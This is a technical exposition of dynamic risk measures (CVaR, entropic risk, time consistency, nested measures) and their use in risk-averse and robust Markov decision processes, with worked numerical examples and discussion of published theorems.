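An agent that fully trusts its probabilities can still make a plan and later abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose the agent measures risk by CVaR at level 0.75, the average loss over the worst three quarters of outcomes. It first flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the agent loses 10. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that wins 10 or loses 4 with equal probability.

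At the start, the agent judges each plan by its average total payoff over the worst three quarters of outcomes. If it plans to take the sure 0, these consist of the −10, with probability 0.5, and half of the 0 outcome, so the average is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = −6.67. If it plans to gamble, they consist of the −10 and all of the −4, which has probability 0.25, so the average is (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × (−4))/0.75 = −8. The agent therefore plans to take the sure 0.

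The coin then lands heads, which rules out the loss of 10. The worst three quarters of the gamble now consist of the −4 outcome and half the probability of the gain of 10. They average (0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 0.67, which is better than 0, so the agent gambles after all. It does so without learning anything unanticipated, since its plan only covered what to do on heads.

An agent that foresees this change of mind faces a risk of 8 at the start instead of 6.67. It would pay up to 1.33 to have the gamble removed from its options.

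The dual representation explains the reversal. At level 0.75, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 4/3. At the start, it raises the probability of −10 from 0.5 to 0.667 and that of −4 from 0.25 to 0.333, which leaves no probability for 10. Under these adjusted probabilities, −4 is certain given heads. Once the agent has reached the heads branch, the same limit lets the adversary raise the probability of −4 only from 0.5 to 0.667.

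### Time consistency and the nested form

A conditional risk measure rho_t assesses a payoff with the information available at time t. In the example, rho_1(X) is one number on heads and another on tails, so it is random when viewed from the start. The axioms stay the same, except that a "sure" amount now means one known at time t. If the agent knows the amount m at time t, then rho_t(X + m) = rho_t(X) − m. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of such measures, one for each time.

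Monotonicity and cash invariance imply that rho_t depends only on outcomes that are still possible at time t. Suppose X and Y agree on the heads branch and differ on tails. Let m be 0 on heads and very large on tails. Then X ≤ Y + m everywhere, so rho_1(X) ≥ rho_1(Y) − m. Since m is 0 on heads, rho_1(X) ≥ rho_1(Y) there. Swapping X and Y gives equality, so what the agent would have received on tails has no effect on its risk on heads.

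A dynamic risk measure is time consistent if a payoff that is at most as risky as another in every scenario tomorrow is also at most as risky today:

rho_{t+1}(X) ≤ rho_{t+1}(Y) in every scenario implies rho_t(X) ≤ rho_t(Y).

Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, show that this is the same as the recursion

rho_t(X) = rho_t(−rho_{t+1}(X)).

The agent will know the certainty equivalent −rho_{t+1}(X) tomorrow, and its risk then will be rho_{t+1}(X), the same as that of X. Time consistency requires two payoffs with equal risk in every scenario tomorrow to have equal risk today, which gives the recursion rho_t(X) = rho_t(−rho_{t+1}(X)). Conversely, if the recursion holds, a payoff with lower risk in every scenario tomorrow has a higher certainty equivalent, and so has lower risk today because rho_t is monotone.

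A time-consistent agent works backwards. It replaces each state at the last step by its certainty equivalent, then evaluates the step before, and so on to the start. Cheridito and Kupper construct time-consistent risk measures this way, by choosing any one-step risk measure for each step and chaining them together. Every time-consistent measure can be built like this. These are called nested risk measures, whereas a static measure is applied once to the total.

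In the example, the nested agent first replaces the gamble on heads with 0.67. At the start it faces −10 or 0.67 with equal probability, and the worst three quarters of outcomes average (0.5 × (−10) + 0.25 × 0.67)/0.75 = −6.44. The table gives the risks, so lower is better.

| Evaluation with CVaR at level 0.75 | Sure 0 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff, judged at the start | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| Remaining payoff, judged on heads | 0 | −0.67 |
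| Nested, judged at the start | 6.67 | 6.44 |

The nested agent plans to gamble and does gamble.

Acciaio and Penner state that, among convex measures with the usual continuity property, no choice of later measure is time-consistent with CVaR at the start. The same tree illustrates why. If tails pays 10 instead of costing 10, the total payoff has a CVaR of −5.33 with the gamble and −3.33 with the sure 0, so the agent now plans to gamble. Its preferred action on heads depends on what it would have received on tails, so a later measure that depends only on future payoffs cannot agree with both plans.

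### Entropic risk and the tower property

The entropic measure has no such conflict. Conditional on the information at time t, it is

rho_t(X) = (1/beta) log E_t[exp(−beta X)],

where E_t is the expectation given that information. Inserting rho_{t+1}(X) into the recursion gives

rho_t(−rho_{t+1}(X)) = (1/beta) log E_t[exp(beta rho_{t+1}(X))] = (1/beta) log E_t[E_{t+1}[exp(−beta X)]].

The logarithm that ends the calculation for one time step cancels the exponential that begins the calculation for the time step before. By the tower property of expectations, the average of tomorrow's averages is today's average, so the right-hand side is rho_t(X).

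With beta = 0.1, the gamble on heads has a risk of −0.73, so the agent prefers it to the sure 0. At the start, the total payoff has a risk of 6.01 with the gamble and 6.20 without it, and the nested calculation gives the same two numbers.

Beta must stay constant over time, or the agent may not follow its own plan. An agent with beta = 0.1 at the start plans to gamble, but if its beta has risen to 0.2 by the time it reaches the gamble, the gamble has a risk of 0.83 and the agent turns it down. Acciaio and Penner discuss a one-sided condition that they consider suitable for a regulator, which is that rho_t(−rho_{t+1}(X)) never exceeds rho_t(X). Today's capital is then enough, by today's standard, to cover tomorrow's capital requirement. An entropic measure whose beta never rises satisfies this condition.

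### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that the entropic family is the only one with this combination of properties. Their theorem concerns dynamic risk measures that are

- time consistent;
- law-invariant at the start, which is a condition on rho_0 alone;
- relevant, meaning that a payoff that loses some fixed amount in an event of positive probability, and is 0 otherwise, always has positive risk.

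Every such measure is entropic for some beta, including the limits −E[X] at beta = 0 and the worst case at beta = infinity. The theorem also allows negative values of beta, which describe risk-seeking agents, but convexity excludes them. Only the two limits are coherent. The relevance condition excludes the best-case measure, which assigns no risk to a loss that might not happen. Law-invariant convex measures always satisfy this condition. The theorem assumes that every step brings enough new randomness to produce any distribution.

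The reason is that these properties together lead to the independence axiom. Let X and Y be two payoffs with equal risk at the start. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a third payoff Z on tails and, on heads, a copy of X whose randomness all comes after the toss. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, on heads, this copy has the same risk as X had at the start, and the same holds for a copy of Y. So replacing the copy of X with the copy of Y leaves the risk after the toss unchanged, and by time consistency the risk before the toss is unchanged too. Independence leads to expected utility, and cash invariance then leaves only linear and exponential utility. When Kupper and Schachermayer replace cash invariance with continuity and strict monotonicity, they obtain the certainty equivalents of all expected-utility agents with a continuous, strictly increasing utility function.

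The original proof uses coin tosses. Suppose the agent demands a sure 0.05 before it will accept a toss for plus or minus 1. An entropic agent with beta close to 0.1 demands the same. A payoff can be built by adding up many such tosses, each with its 0.05, until a stopping rule is met. For both agents each further toss has risk 0, so both value the whole sequence at its starting point. With a suitable stopping rule, the final distribution can come close to any bounded distribution, and as close as one likes if the tosses are small. The two agents therefore agree on every payoff, so the compensation an agent demands for very small tosses determines how it values every gamble.

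Less demanding forms of consistency admit more measures. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a theorem by Stefan Weber, who required only that a payoff acceptable in every scenario tomorrow be acceptable today, and that a payoff unacceptable in every scenario tomorrow be unacceptable today. The law-invariant convex measures that meet this requirement are the shortfall measures, which accept X when E[l(−X)] is at most r. Today's expected value of l(−X) is the average of its expected values in tomorrow's scenarios, so if those are all at most r, today's is too.

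CVaR fails even this test. Suppose a coin toss leads to a fair gamble on 8 or −4 if it lands heads, and to 0 if it lands tails. At level 0.75, the payoff has risk 0 after either result, so it will certainly be acceptable tomorrow. Today its risk is (0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 1.33, so it is not acceptable. A bank using this rule would set aside capital now that it is sure to release after the toss.

### When the news arrives

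Law invariance is a strong assumption in this theorem because it requires two payoffs with the same final distribution to have equal risk, even if the agent learns the outcome of one long before the other. In *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) replace it with adapted law invariance, which requires equal risk only if information about the two payoffs also arrives in the same way.

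This weaker assumption allows many measures outside the entropic family. For relevant, time-consistent measures with the Fatou property, Beiglböck and colleagues prove that adapted law invariance holds exactly when each step applies a law-invariant measure, which may differ between steps, to the distribution of the next step's value given what the agent knows so far. The dynamic measure is convex if and only if all the one-step measures are, and likewise for coherence. In the coherent case, each step takes a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs, as in Kusuoka's theorem, and nested CVaR is the simplest example.

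A time-consistent risk measure can assign different risks to the same distribution of losses, depending on when the uncertainty is resolved. An entropic agent might use beta = 0.1 for the first step and 0.2 for the second. Chaining the two steps is time consistent, but a coin toss for plus or minus 10 has a risk of 4.34 in the first step and 6.63 in the second. Timing can also matter when every step uses the same measure. Under nested CVaR at level 0.75, a loss of 10 with probability 1/4 has a risk of 3.33 if a single draw decides it. If the loss instead occurs only after two bad coin tosses, the risk is 6.67 after the first bad toss and 0.5 × 6.67/0.75 = 4.44 at the start.

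Whether this sensitivity is a flaw depends on the problem. Early news can be useful to an agent that can act on it, but in these two cases the agent has nothing to decide. Estimating a nested measure also requires a record or model of what the agent knew at each step, not just the final payoffs.

Beiglböck and colleagues also strengthen the original theorem by showing that two steps, rather than the infinite sequence in Kupper and Schachermayer's proof, are enough to force the entropic form, without assuming convexity or any continuity. The restriction to this form therefore comes from ignoring when information arrives, and it applies even over short horizons.

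### Penalties along the path

Time consistency has a simple counterpart in the dual representation. Write D_t(Q) for the penalty at time t and d_t(Q) for the penalty that belongs to the single step from t to t + 1. Acciaio and Penner show that, for measures that are continuous from above, time consistency is equivalent to

D_t(Q) = d_t(Q) + E_Q[D_{t+1}(Q) given the information at time t].

Applying this repeatedly over a finite horizon makes D_0(Q) the expected sum of the one-step penalties under Q. Each penalty is for the change the adversary makes at that step, and only the states the agent reaches contribute to the sum.

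In the gamble example with entropic risk at beta = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of tails from 0.5 to 0.745, which incurs a penalty of 1.26. On heads, it raises the probability of −4 from 0.5 to 0.802, which incurs a penalty of 1.96. Heads now has probability 0.255, so the second penalty adds 0.50 on average, for a total of 1.75. The expected loss under the adversary's probabilities is 7.76, and subtracting the total penalty gives a risk of 6.01.

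The adversary's plan is also consistent over time. If Q is the worst distribution at the start, it is still the worst at every later state that Q can reach. After heads, the entropic adversary gives the −4 a probability of 0.802, as it would if the game began there. Under static CVaR, the adversary planned at the start to make the −4 certain after heads, but on reaching heads gave it a probability of only 0.667.

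For coherent measures the penalties are 0 or infinite, and the recursion becomes a condition on the set of allowed distributions. If the set contains two distributions, it must also contain the one that follows the first up to some time and the second from then on, where the switch may depend on what has happened so far. Static CVaR violates this condition because it lets the adversary multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/lambda. Nested CVaR applies this limit separately at each step, so over n steps the adversary can multiply the probability of a path by as much as (1/lambda)^n.

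Föllmer and Penner (2006), in *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions*, studied how these penalties evolve, including over an infinite horizon. With an infinite horizon, time consistency does not guarantee that the required capital eventually covers the actual loss. If the capital falls short, part of the penalty cannot be assigned to any individual step. In continuous time, the sum of the penalties over steps becomes an integral along the path, under conditions that Zheng (2025), in *Representation theorems for dynamic convex risk measures*, extends to unbounded payoffs.

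### What nesting buys and what it costs

The main argument for nested measures is that an agent can carry out its own plan without binding itself to it, and never gives up reward to remove an option it would later want. Planning is also simpler, because the agent can decide what to do in each state without considering how it got there or what might have happened elsewhere. Bellman equations for risk-averse agents depend on this, while an agent with a static CVaR objective has to keep track of extra information about its past.

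An agent that uses a nested measure gives up the objective it may have started with. A pension fund that cares about the worst 5% of final outcomes wants a static CVaR, and no nested measure gives that number. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) names interpretability as the main appeal of static measures and calls nested ones typically hard to interpret. The reversal example supports this, because no single share of worst outcomes describes what the agent is minimising. The nested risk of 6.44 for the gamble equals the static CVaR at level 0.82, but the nested risk of 6.67 for the sure 0 equals the static CVaR at level 0.75.

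Rojas and Lee also argue that nested measures are incompatible with continual learning, in which an agent keeps adapting indefinitely, because time consistency would prevent new observations from changing how risky one payoff is relative to another. But time consistency excludes only a reversal that happens in every scenario, which the agent could have predicted. For example, the risk-neutral measure is time consistent, yet an agent that uses it is indifferent between a bet on heads and a bet on tails until the coin lands, and strongly prefers one afterward. Their concern has more force when the environment changes in ways the agent's model never included, because the recursion covers only the model's scenarios.

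A more serious problem is that nested measures can become very conservative as the number of steps grows. If a fixed period is divided into n independent fair tosses that each win or lose 1/√n, the total has variance 1 for every n. Nested CVaR at level 0.75 assigns each toss a risk of one third of its size, which adds up to √n/3 for the total. That is 0.33 for one toss, 3.33 for a hundred and 33.3 for ten thousand. As n grows, the static CVaR of the total approaches about 0.42, and the entropic risk at beta = 0.1 approaches about 0.05. A modeller who switches from daily to hourly steps and keeps the level at 0.75 therefore unintentionally makes the agent more cautious.

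Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, give an example in which the nested risk is infinite. A process costs 1 per step and stops after each step with probability 1/2, so the expected total cost is 2. Let v be the nested CVaR at level lambda. After the first step, the remaining risk is v with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The adversary can raise the probability of continuing from 1/2 to 1/(2 lambda), as long as this is at most 1, so

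v = 1 + v/(2 lambda), which gives v = 2 lambda/(2 lambda − 1).

The risk is 3 when lambda is 0.75, 6 when it is 0.6, and 51 when it is 0.51. Once lambda is 1/2 or less, the adversary can make the process continue with probability 1 at every step, so the equation becomes v = 1 + v, which has no finite solution.

The static CVaR of the total cost stays moderate. At level 1/2 it is 3, the average over the half of runs that last at least two steps. Even at level 0.01 it is about 8.6, because very long runs are rare and at that level the static adversary can make them at most 100 times as likely.

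Static evaluation can also give an infinite risk. The entropic risk of the same process, which is equal under static and nested evaluation, is 2.11 at beta = 0.1 and infinite once beta reaches log 2, about 0.69. Some nested measures stay finite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński show that nested mean-semideviation gives 4/(2 − kappa), which is at most 4 for every kappa between 0 and 1, because its adversary can raise the probability of continuing to at most 3/4. Their general condition for a finite risk is, roughly, that the process must stop soon enough under every sequence of distributions the adversary may choose.

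Discounting also keeps the risk finite, but nested CVaR can still ignore the chance that the process stops. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected cost is 1.90, while nested CVaR at any level of 1/2 or below is 20, the discounted cost of a process that never stops.

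## Control problems with a known model

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can find its best policy by computation alone. The difficulty of the computation depends mainly on whether the agent applies its risk measure to the total payoff or step by step. Without discounting, the entropic risk measure gives the same answer both ways. It entered control theory about thirty years before anyone stated the axioms of a convex risk measure.

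### Exponential costs

Glauner (2020), in *Robust and Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Applications to Dynamic Optimal Reinsurance*, traces risk-sensitive MDPs to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. They replaced the expected total with the certainty equivalent under an exponential utility. With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, their agent minimises E[exp(−beta X)]. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each reward becomes a factor:

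W_t(s) = min over a of { exp(−beta r(s, a)) × sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) W_{t+1}(s') },

with W = 1 after the last step. The certainty equivalent from state s is −(1/beta) log W_t(s). This takes no more work than the risk-neutral recursion.

In 1973 David Jacobson applied exponential costs to the standard problem of control engineering, which has linear dynamics, normally distributed noise and quadratic costs. A one-step example shows what this changes. The system is in state x, the controller applies a push u, and the next state is x + u + w, where the noise w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The cost is u² plus the square of the next state, and the payoff X is minus this cost. The goal is to end near 0 without pushing hard.

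Write m = x + u for the point the controller aims at. For beta below 0.5, the expectation of exp(beta (m + w)²) is exp(beta m²/(1 − 2 beta)) divided by the square root of 1 − 2 beta, so

rho(X) = u² + m²/(1 − 2 beta) − (1/(2 beta)) log(1 − 2 beta).

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −x/(2 − 2 beta). As beta tends to 0, the best push tends to −x/2, which takes the system halfway to the target. At beta = 0.25 it is −2x/3, and it approaches −x as beta approaches 0.5. For beta ≥ 0.5, the risk is infinite whatever the controller does, because large values of w² are not rare enough to offset the exponential.

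A risk-neutral controller pushes by −x/2 regardless of how noisy the system is, because noise of variance v only adds v to its expected cost. The risk-averse controller pushes by −x/(2 − 2 beta v), so it pushes harder when the system is noisier.

A longer horizon lowers the limit on beta. If the controller acts twice and incurs the same kind of cost each time, its risk becomes infinite once beta reaches about 0.293, because a deviation at the first step also causes costs at the second. As the number of steps grows, the limit falls towards 0.25. An engineer who tunes beta on a short problem and then lengthens the horizon may therefore find that no controller has finite risk.

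### An opponent in place of noise

In the dual representation, an adversary replaces the noise distribution, subject to a penalty. For the entropic measure and a given m, the adversary's best choice is a normal distribution with mean 2 beta m/(1 − 2 beta) and variance 1/(1 − 2 beta). At beta = 0.25, the controller aims at m = x/3, and the adversary shifts the mean of the noise by x/3 in the same direction and doubles the variance.

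The randomness can be dropped altogether. Let an opponent choose a number w and pay w²/(2 beta) for it, which is the entropic penalty for shifting the mean of the noise to w. The most it can gain is

max over w of { (m + w)² − w²/(2 beta) } = m²/(1 − 2 beta).

This is the same term as in the risk formula, so the controller chooses the same push. Jacobson pointed out this link between exponential costs and deterministic games.

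Control engineers later reached the same game from another direction. H-infinity control, which they developed in the 1980s, assigns no probabilities to disturbances. It looks for a controller that keeps the cost below a fixed multiple of the disturbance's energy, plus a term for the starting state. In the one-step problem, the push −x/(2 − 2 beta) guarantees, for every x and w,

u² + (x + u + w)² ≤ x²/(2 − 2 beta) + w²/(2 beta).

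With beta = 0.25, the right-hand side is 2x²/3 + 2w². Starting from x = 3, the controller pushes by −2, and a disturbance of 1 brings the cost to 8, which equals the bound. With the risk-neutral push of −1.5, the guarantee fails, because a disturbance of 1.5 brings the cost to 11.25, above the bound of 10.5. But the risk-neutral push has a lower expected cost under the assumed noise, 5.5 compared with 6.

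No controller can guarantee a bound below 1 times w² in this problem. The multiple 1/(2 beta) reaches 1 at beta = 0.5, where the entropic risk becomes infinite. In 1988 Keith Glover and John Doyle established the general connection between exponential costs and H-infinity bounds for linear systems.

### The risk-averse Bellman equation

For other risk measures, the agent can nest one-step measures. The general nested form lets the measure at each step depend on the whole history, so a policy might have to remember all of it. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes*, solved this problem with Markov risk measures. In the form that Çavuş and Ruszczyński use, the one-step measure is a function of the current state, the transition distribution and the payoff attached to each possible next state, so the past matters only through the current state. For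 each state and distribution, the measure is a coherent measure of the payoff.

The degree of caution can depend on the state. For example, an agent can use CVaR at level 0.9 in most states and at level 0.2 near bankruptcy. Since wealth can be part of the state, this weakens the objection that a cash-invariant measure implies the same appetite for risk before and after a ruinous loss.

Write rho_{s,a}(V) for the risk of the payoff V(s') when the next state s' follows P(· | s, a). The agent knows the current reward, so cash invariance takes it out of the risk, and the optimal value satisfies

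V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − gamma × rho_{s,a}(V) }.

With rho = −E this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

The proof given earlier for the risk-neutral case also shows that this equation has exactly one solution. It needs only that if two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages differ by at most d. Monotonicity and cash invariance give risks the same property, so gamma again shrinks the difference in every round. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side therefore converges to V from any starting guess, with the same guaranteed rate as in the risk-neutral case. Kopa and Šmíd (2022) prove this contraction in *Contractivity of Bellman Operator in Risk Averse Dynamic Programming with Infinite Horizon* and demonstrate it with value iteration. Choosing a maximising action in each state gives an optimal policy that needs no memory.

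The argument does not use convexity, so a nested value at risk also has a Bellman equation. Bäuerle and Glauner extend the recursion to continuous states and unbounded costs in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020). For an infinite horizon in this setting, Glauner's thesis requires the risk measure to be coherent.

In the earlier two-state example, waiting pays 5 and leads with probability 0.5 to the bad state, which is worth −20. A risk-neutral agent waits, for a value of −8.57 against −9 for grabbing. Under nested CVaR at level 0.9, the adversary raises the chance of the bad state to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. Waiting for as long as possible is then worth

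(5 − 19 × 0.556)/(1 − 0.95 × 0.444) ≈ −9.62,

and the agent grabs. It switches as soon as the level drops below about 0.959. That is a very mild degree of risk aversion, and it suffices because the advantage of waiting was small.

Evaluating a fixed policy is harder than in the risk-neutral case, where it only requires solving a set of linear equations. The adversary's choice depends on which next states are worse, which the agent doesn't know until it has the values. Ruszczyński uses a version of Newton's method that alternates between solving for the values and updating the adversary's probabilities. In the example, it starts from the reference probabilities and gets a value of −8.57 for waiting. The bad state is the worse one, so the adversary shifts probability to it, and solving again gives −9.62. The ranking of the states has not changed, so the calculation stops.

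### Nested risk as distrust of the model

Substituting the dual representation into the Bellman equation gives

V(s) = max over a of min over Q of { r(s, a) + gamma × (E_Q[V] + D_{s,a}(Q)) },

where D_{s,a} is the penalty of the one-step measure. For a coherent measure, the agent maximises its expected total while an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities from a fixed set at every step. This is the Bellman equation of a robust MDP. An agent that trusts its model and uses nested CVaR at level 0.9 therefore acts exactly like a risk-neutral agent that thinks each transition probability could be up to 11% higher than the model states. In the two-state example, it waits only if it can rule out a chance of more than 0.522 of falling into the bad state.

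Osogami proved this in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, first for CVaR and then for weighted averages of CVaRs. He extended the result because a single CVaR level is crude: at a low level the adversary can remove all probability from the good outcomes, and at a high level it can hardly raise the probability of the bad ones. The extension uses a concave function g and lets the adversary give any group of next states with reference probability t a probability of at most g(t). For CVaR, g(t) = min(t/lambda, 1). For an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at level 0.2, g(t) = 0.5t + 0.5 min(5t, 1), so a next state with probability 0.1 can rise to 0.3, and the best next states keep at least half of their probability. Osogami also lets the adversary distort the distribution of the immediate cost, which corresponds to an agent that is also averse to randomness in that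 cost.

When the measure is convex but not coherent, the penalty takes intermediate values, and the result is a soft robust MDP. Zhang and colleagues prove the equivalence for every convex one-step measure on a finite MDP. The adversary pays gamma × D at each step, discounted like the rewards. They allow it to change the transition probabilities over time, and the agent to use its whole history, and show that neither gains anything. Some optimal policy is fixed and deterministic, and some worst-case set of transition probabilities is the same at every step. (Their formulation differs from Ruszczyński's only for randomised policies.)

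With a nested entropic measure and beta = 0.1, the adversary in the two-state example raises the probability of the bad state to 0.75 when the agent considers waiting, and incurs a penalty of 1.31. Waiting once and then grabbing has a value of −10.14, so this agent also grabs. Osogami proved a similar equivalence for exponential costs over a finite horizon, where the adversary's total penalty is the expected sum of the relative entropies along the path, divided by beta.

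These results make nested measures easier to interpret, because the set of transition probabilities that a nested CVaR agent guards against is easy to state and to compare with data. Glauner notes, however, that although the nested objective can also be written as a single risk measure of the total cost, that measure depends on the agent's policy except in special cases.

### Rectangularity

The equivalence depends on the adversary choosing a distribution separately for each state and action, so that its choice for one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices for the others. A set of models with this property is called (s, a)-rectangular. Under the weaker condition of s-rectangularity, the choices are separate for each state but may be linked between actions in the same state. Glauner reports that Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui found in 2005 that a Bellman equation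 for robust MDPs depends on a condition of this kind. Grand-Clément likewise credits rectangularity with making the classical fixed-point algorithms work.

Many real uncertainties are not rectangular, because one unknown number affects several transitions. Grand-Clément gives an example with a starting state and two other states, G and B. The reward is 1 in G and 0 in B, and both states lead back to the start. One action leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise, and the other leads to B with probability p and to G otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95, and the agent knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

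A rectangular adversary uses p = 0.3 against the first action and p = 0.7 against the second, so each reaches G with probability only 0.3. The agent's guaranteed value is

0.95 × 0.3/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 2.92,

whatever it does. But p cannot be 0.3 and 0.7 at the same time. If p is a single fixed number, an agent that alternates between the two actions is sure of at least 4.77, because a p that hurts one action helps the other. At p = 0.5 every policy is worth 4.87, so no guarantee could be much better. The alternating agent must keep count of its visits, however, and the ordinary Bellman recursion would never find its plan.

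Rectangularity therefore simplifies the computation, but it means guarding against combinations of errors that may be impossible. Nested risk measures always produce rectangular sets. Rectangularity is the same condition that, as noted earlier, time consistency places on coherent measures.

A static CVaR corresponds to a non-rectangular uncertainty set. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, interpret it as the expected cost under the worst modelling errors within a total error budget. If lambda is 0.5, the errors can at most double the probability of any path, so if they multiply the probability of the first step by 1.5, they can multiply the probability of the rest of that path by at most 1.33.

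### Static objectives and a target

An agent that wants to minimise the CVaR of its total payoff can still use dynamic programming if it remembers more than the current state. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott reduced the problem to an ordinary MDP with an extended state in *Markov Decision Processes with Average‐Value‐at‐Risk criteria* (2011). Their starting point is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which we can write with a target b = −z:

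CVaR(X) = min over b of { −b + (1/lambda) E[(b − X)^+] }.

For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise the expected shortfall below it. After a reward of r now, the remaining rewards must supply b − r, and dividing by gamma expresses that amount in the next period's units. The smallest expected shortfall J therefore satisfies

J(s, b) = min over a of { gamma × sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) J(s', (b − r(s, a))/gamma) }.

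This is an ordinary risk-neutral recursion in which the state consists of s and the amount still needed. After solving it, the agent searches for the best initial target. Both steps are minimisations, so choosing the policy before the target does not change the result.

An agent can stick to a static plan by keeping its initial target, which contains what it needs to know about the other branch. In the earlier example of a reversed plan, with CVaR at level 0.75, the best initial target is 0. On heads, the sure 0 has no shortfall and the gamble on 10 or −4 has an expected shortfall of 2, so the agent takes the sure 0, as planned. An agent that replaces its target on reaching heads will switch to the gamble. If tails pays 10 instead of costing 10, the best initial target is 10. The sure 0 then falls short by 10 and the gamble by an average of 7, so the agent gambles.

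Even if the original MDP has only a handful of states, the agent must also track the amount still needed to reach the target. This amount is continuous, so a computer has to approximate J on a grid. Glauner extends the method to spectral risk measures. These combine CVaRs at many levels, so the agent has to choose a whole function at the start instead of a single target.

### Why splitting the CVaR level fails

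The grid of targets can be large, and many researchers preferred to track a different quantity, the risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from the adversary's budget. Suppose the first random event leads to state s with probability p_s, and the adversary raises this probability to q_s. It has used a factor of q_s/p_s, so in that state it can still multiply probabilities by (1/lambda)/(q_s/p_s), which corresponds to a CVaR at level lambda × q_s/p_s. For any fixed policy,

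CVaR at level lambda of X = max over q of { sum over s of q_s × CVaR at level lambda q_s/p_s of X given s },

where no q_s exceeds p_s/lambda. This formula is correct.

Chow and colleagues turned the CVaR decomposition into a method for finding the best policy. At each state and risk level, their recursion picks the action with the lowest CVaR, which it computes for each action by maximising over the adversary's division of the budget. Several later papers adopted the method, and one applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the method can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the risk levels.

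Their counterexample has a single decision. A fair coin places the agent in state 1 or state 2. State 2 pays 10. In state 1 the agent chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky action that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The level is 0.5, so the adversary can give state 1 any probability. The table shows the resulting risk for some of the adversary's choices.

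| Adversary's probability of state 1 | Risk if the agent plays safe | Risk if the agent takes the risky action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

The agent must commit to a policy before the adversary picks the worst row for that policy. Against the safe action the adversary chooses probability 1, for a risk of 0. Against the risky action it chooses 0.4, for a risk of 14. So the best policy is to play safe. Averaging the worst half of each policy's outcomes gives the same risks. For the safe policy these outcomes are all 0, and for the risky policy they are −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, which average −14.

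The recursion reverses this order, so the agent picks the better action within each row before the adversary chooses a row. The last column is highest at a probability of 0.6, so the recursion gives a risk of −4, which no policy achieves. The two actions are equally good in the recursion at that probability, so it may well return the risky one, whose true risk is 14.

The invalid step is therefore exchanging the minimum over policies and the maximum over the adversary's budget. The exchange can only make the result look better for the agent, because the agent then chooses its policy knowing the adversary's choice. The two orders would agree if a saddle point existed. The usual theorem guaranteeing one requires the risk to be convex in the agent's action probabilities, but CVaR is concave in them. In the earlier elicitability example, a coin toss between two payoffs, each with a CVaR of 10,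 had a CVaR of 12.5.

Hau and colleagues also found that a similar decomposition for entropic value at risk fails even for evaluating a fixed policy. Their corrected version can evaluate a policy but still can't find the best one. The decomposition does work for value at risk, because the agent's certainty equivalent is a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level. Choosing the policy is also a maximization, so there is no need to swap a maximum and a minimum. Recursions that track the accumulated payoff avoid the problem for the same reason.

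### Discounted entropic objectives

The entropic measure needs no target, but discounting complicates it. The agent multiplies beta by the total payoff, and the part of the total that starts tomorrow has a factor of gamma. From tomorrow's point of view, the agent therefore has a risk aversion of gamma × beta. Writing V(s, beta) for the best certainty equivalent from state s, we get

V(s, beta) = max over a of { r(s, a) − gamma × (entropic risk of V(s', gamma beta) with parameter gamma beta) }.

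This equation looks like the risk-averse Bellman equation, except that the risk aversion is multiplied by gamma at every step. The agent becomes less risk-averse over time, because the same reward counts for less and an entropic agent accepts small gambles that it would refuse at full size. The best action in a state can therefore depend on the time step.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) gives an example of this effect, simplified here by omitting the small probabilities that make every state reachable from every other. In state 1 the agent chooses between a careful action, which gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to state 3 with probability 0.1, and a bold action, which gives no immediate reward and leads to state 3 with probability 0.5. Otherwise the agent moves to state 2. State 3 gives a reward of 8, state 2 gives none, and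 both lead back to state 1. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward of a round trip is 4 under the bold action and 1.8 under the careful one. An entropic agent with beta = 1 prefers the careful action, because its certainty equivalent is 1.11, compared with 0.69 for the bold one.

With a discount factor of 0.95, this agent is careful on its visits to state 1 up to step 10. From step 12 on, its effective risk aversion is below about 0.58 and it is bold, even though the situation ahead is the same on every visit.

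Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, prove that this kind of change always stops in a finite MDP. If beta is small enough, a single fixed policy is optimal from the start and remains optimal for every smaller beta. The effective risk aversion shrinks towards 0, so it eventually enters this range, and from then on the agent can keep using that policy. An earlier paper had stated the result, but Bäuerle and colleagues found its proof hard to follow and one of its inequalities wrong. The size of the range of small betas need not vary continuously with the discount factor. With infinitely many states, the policy may never stop changing.

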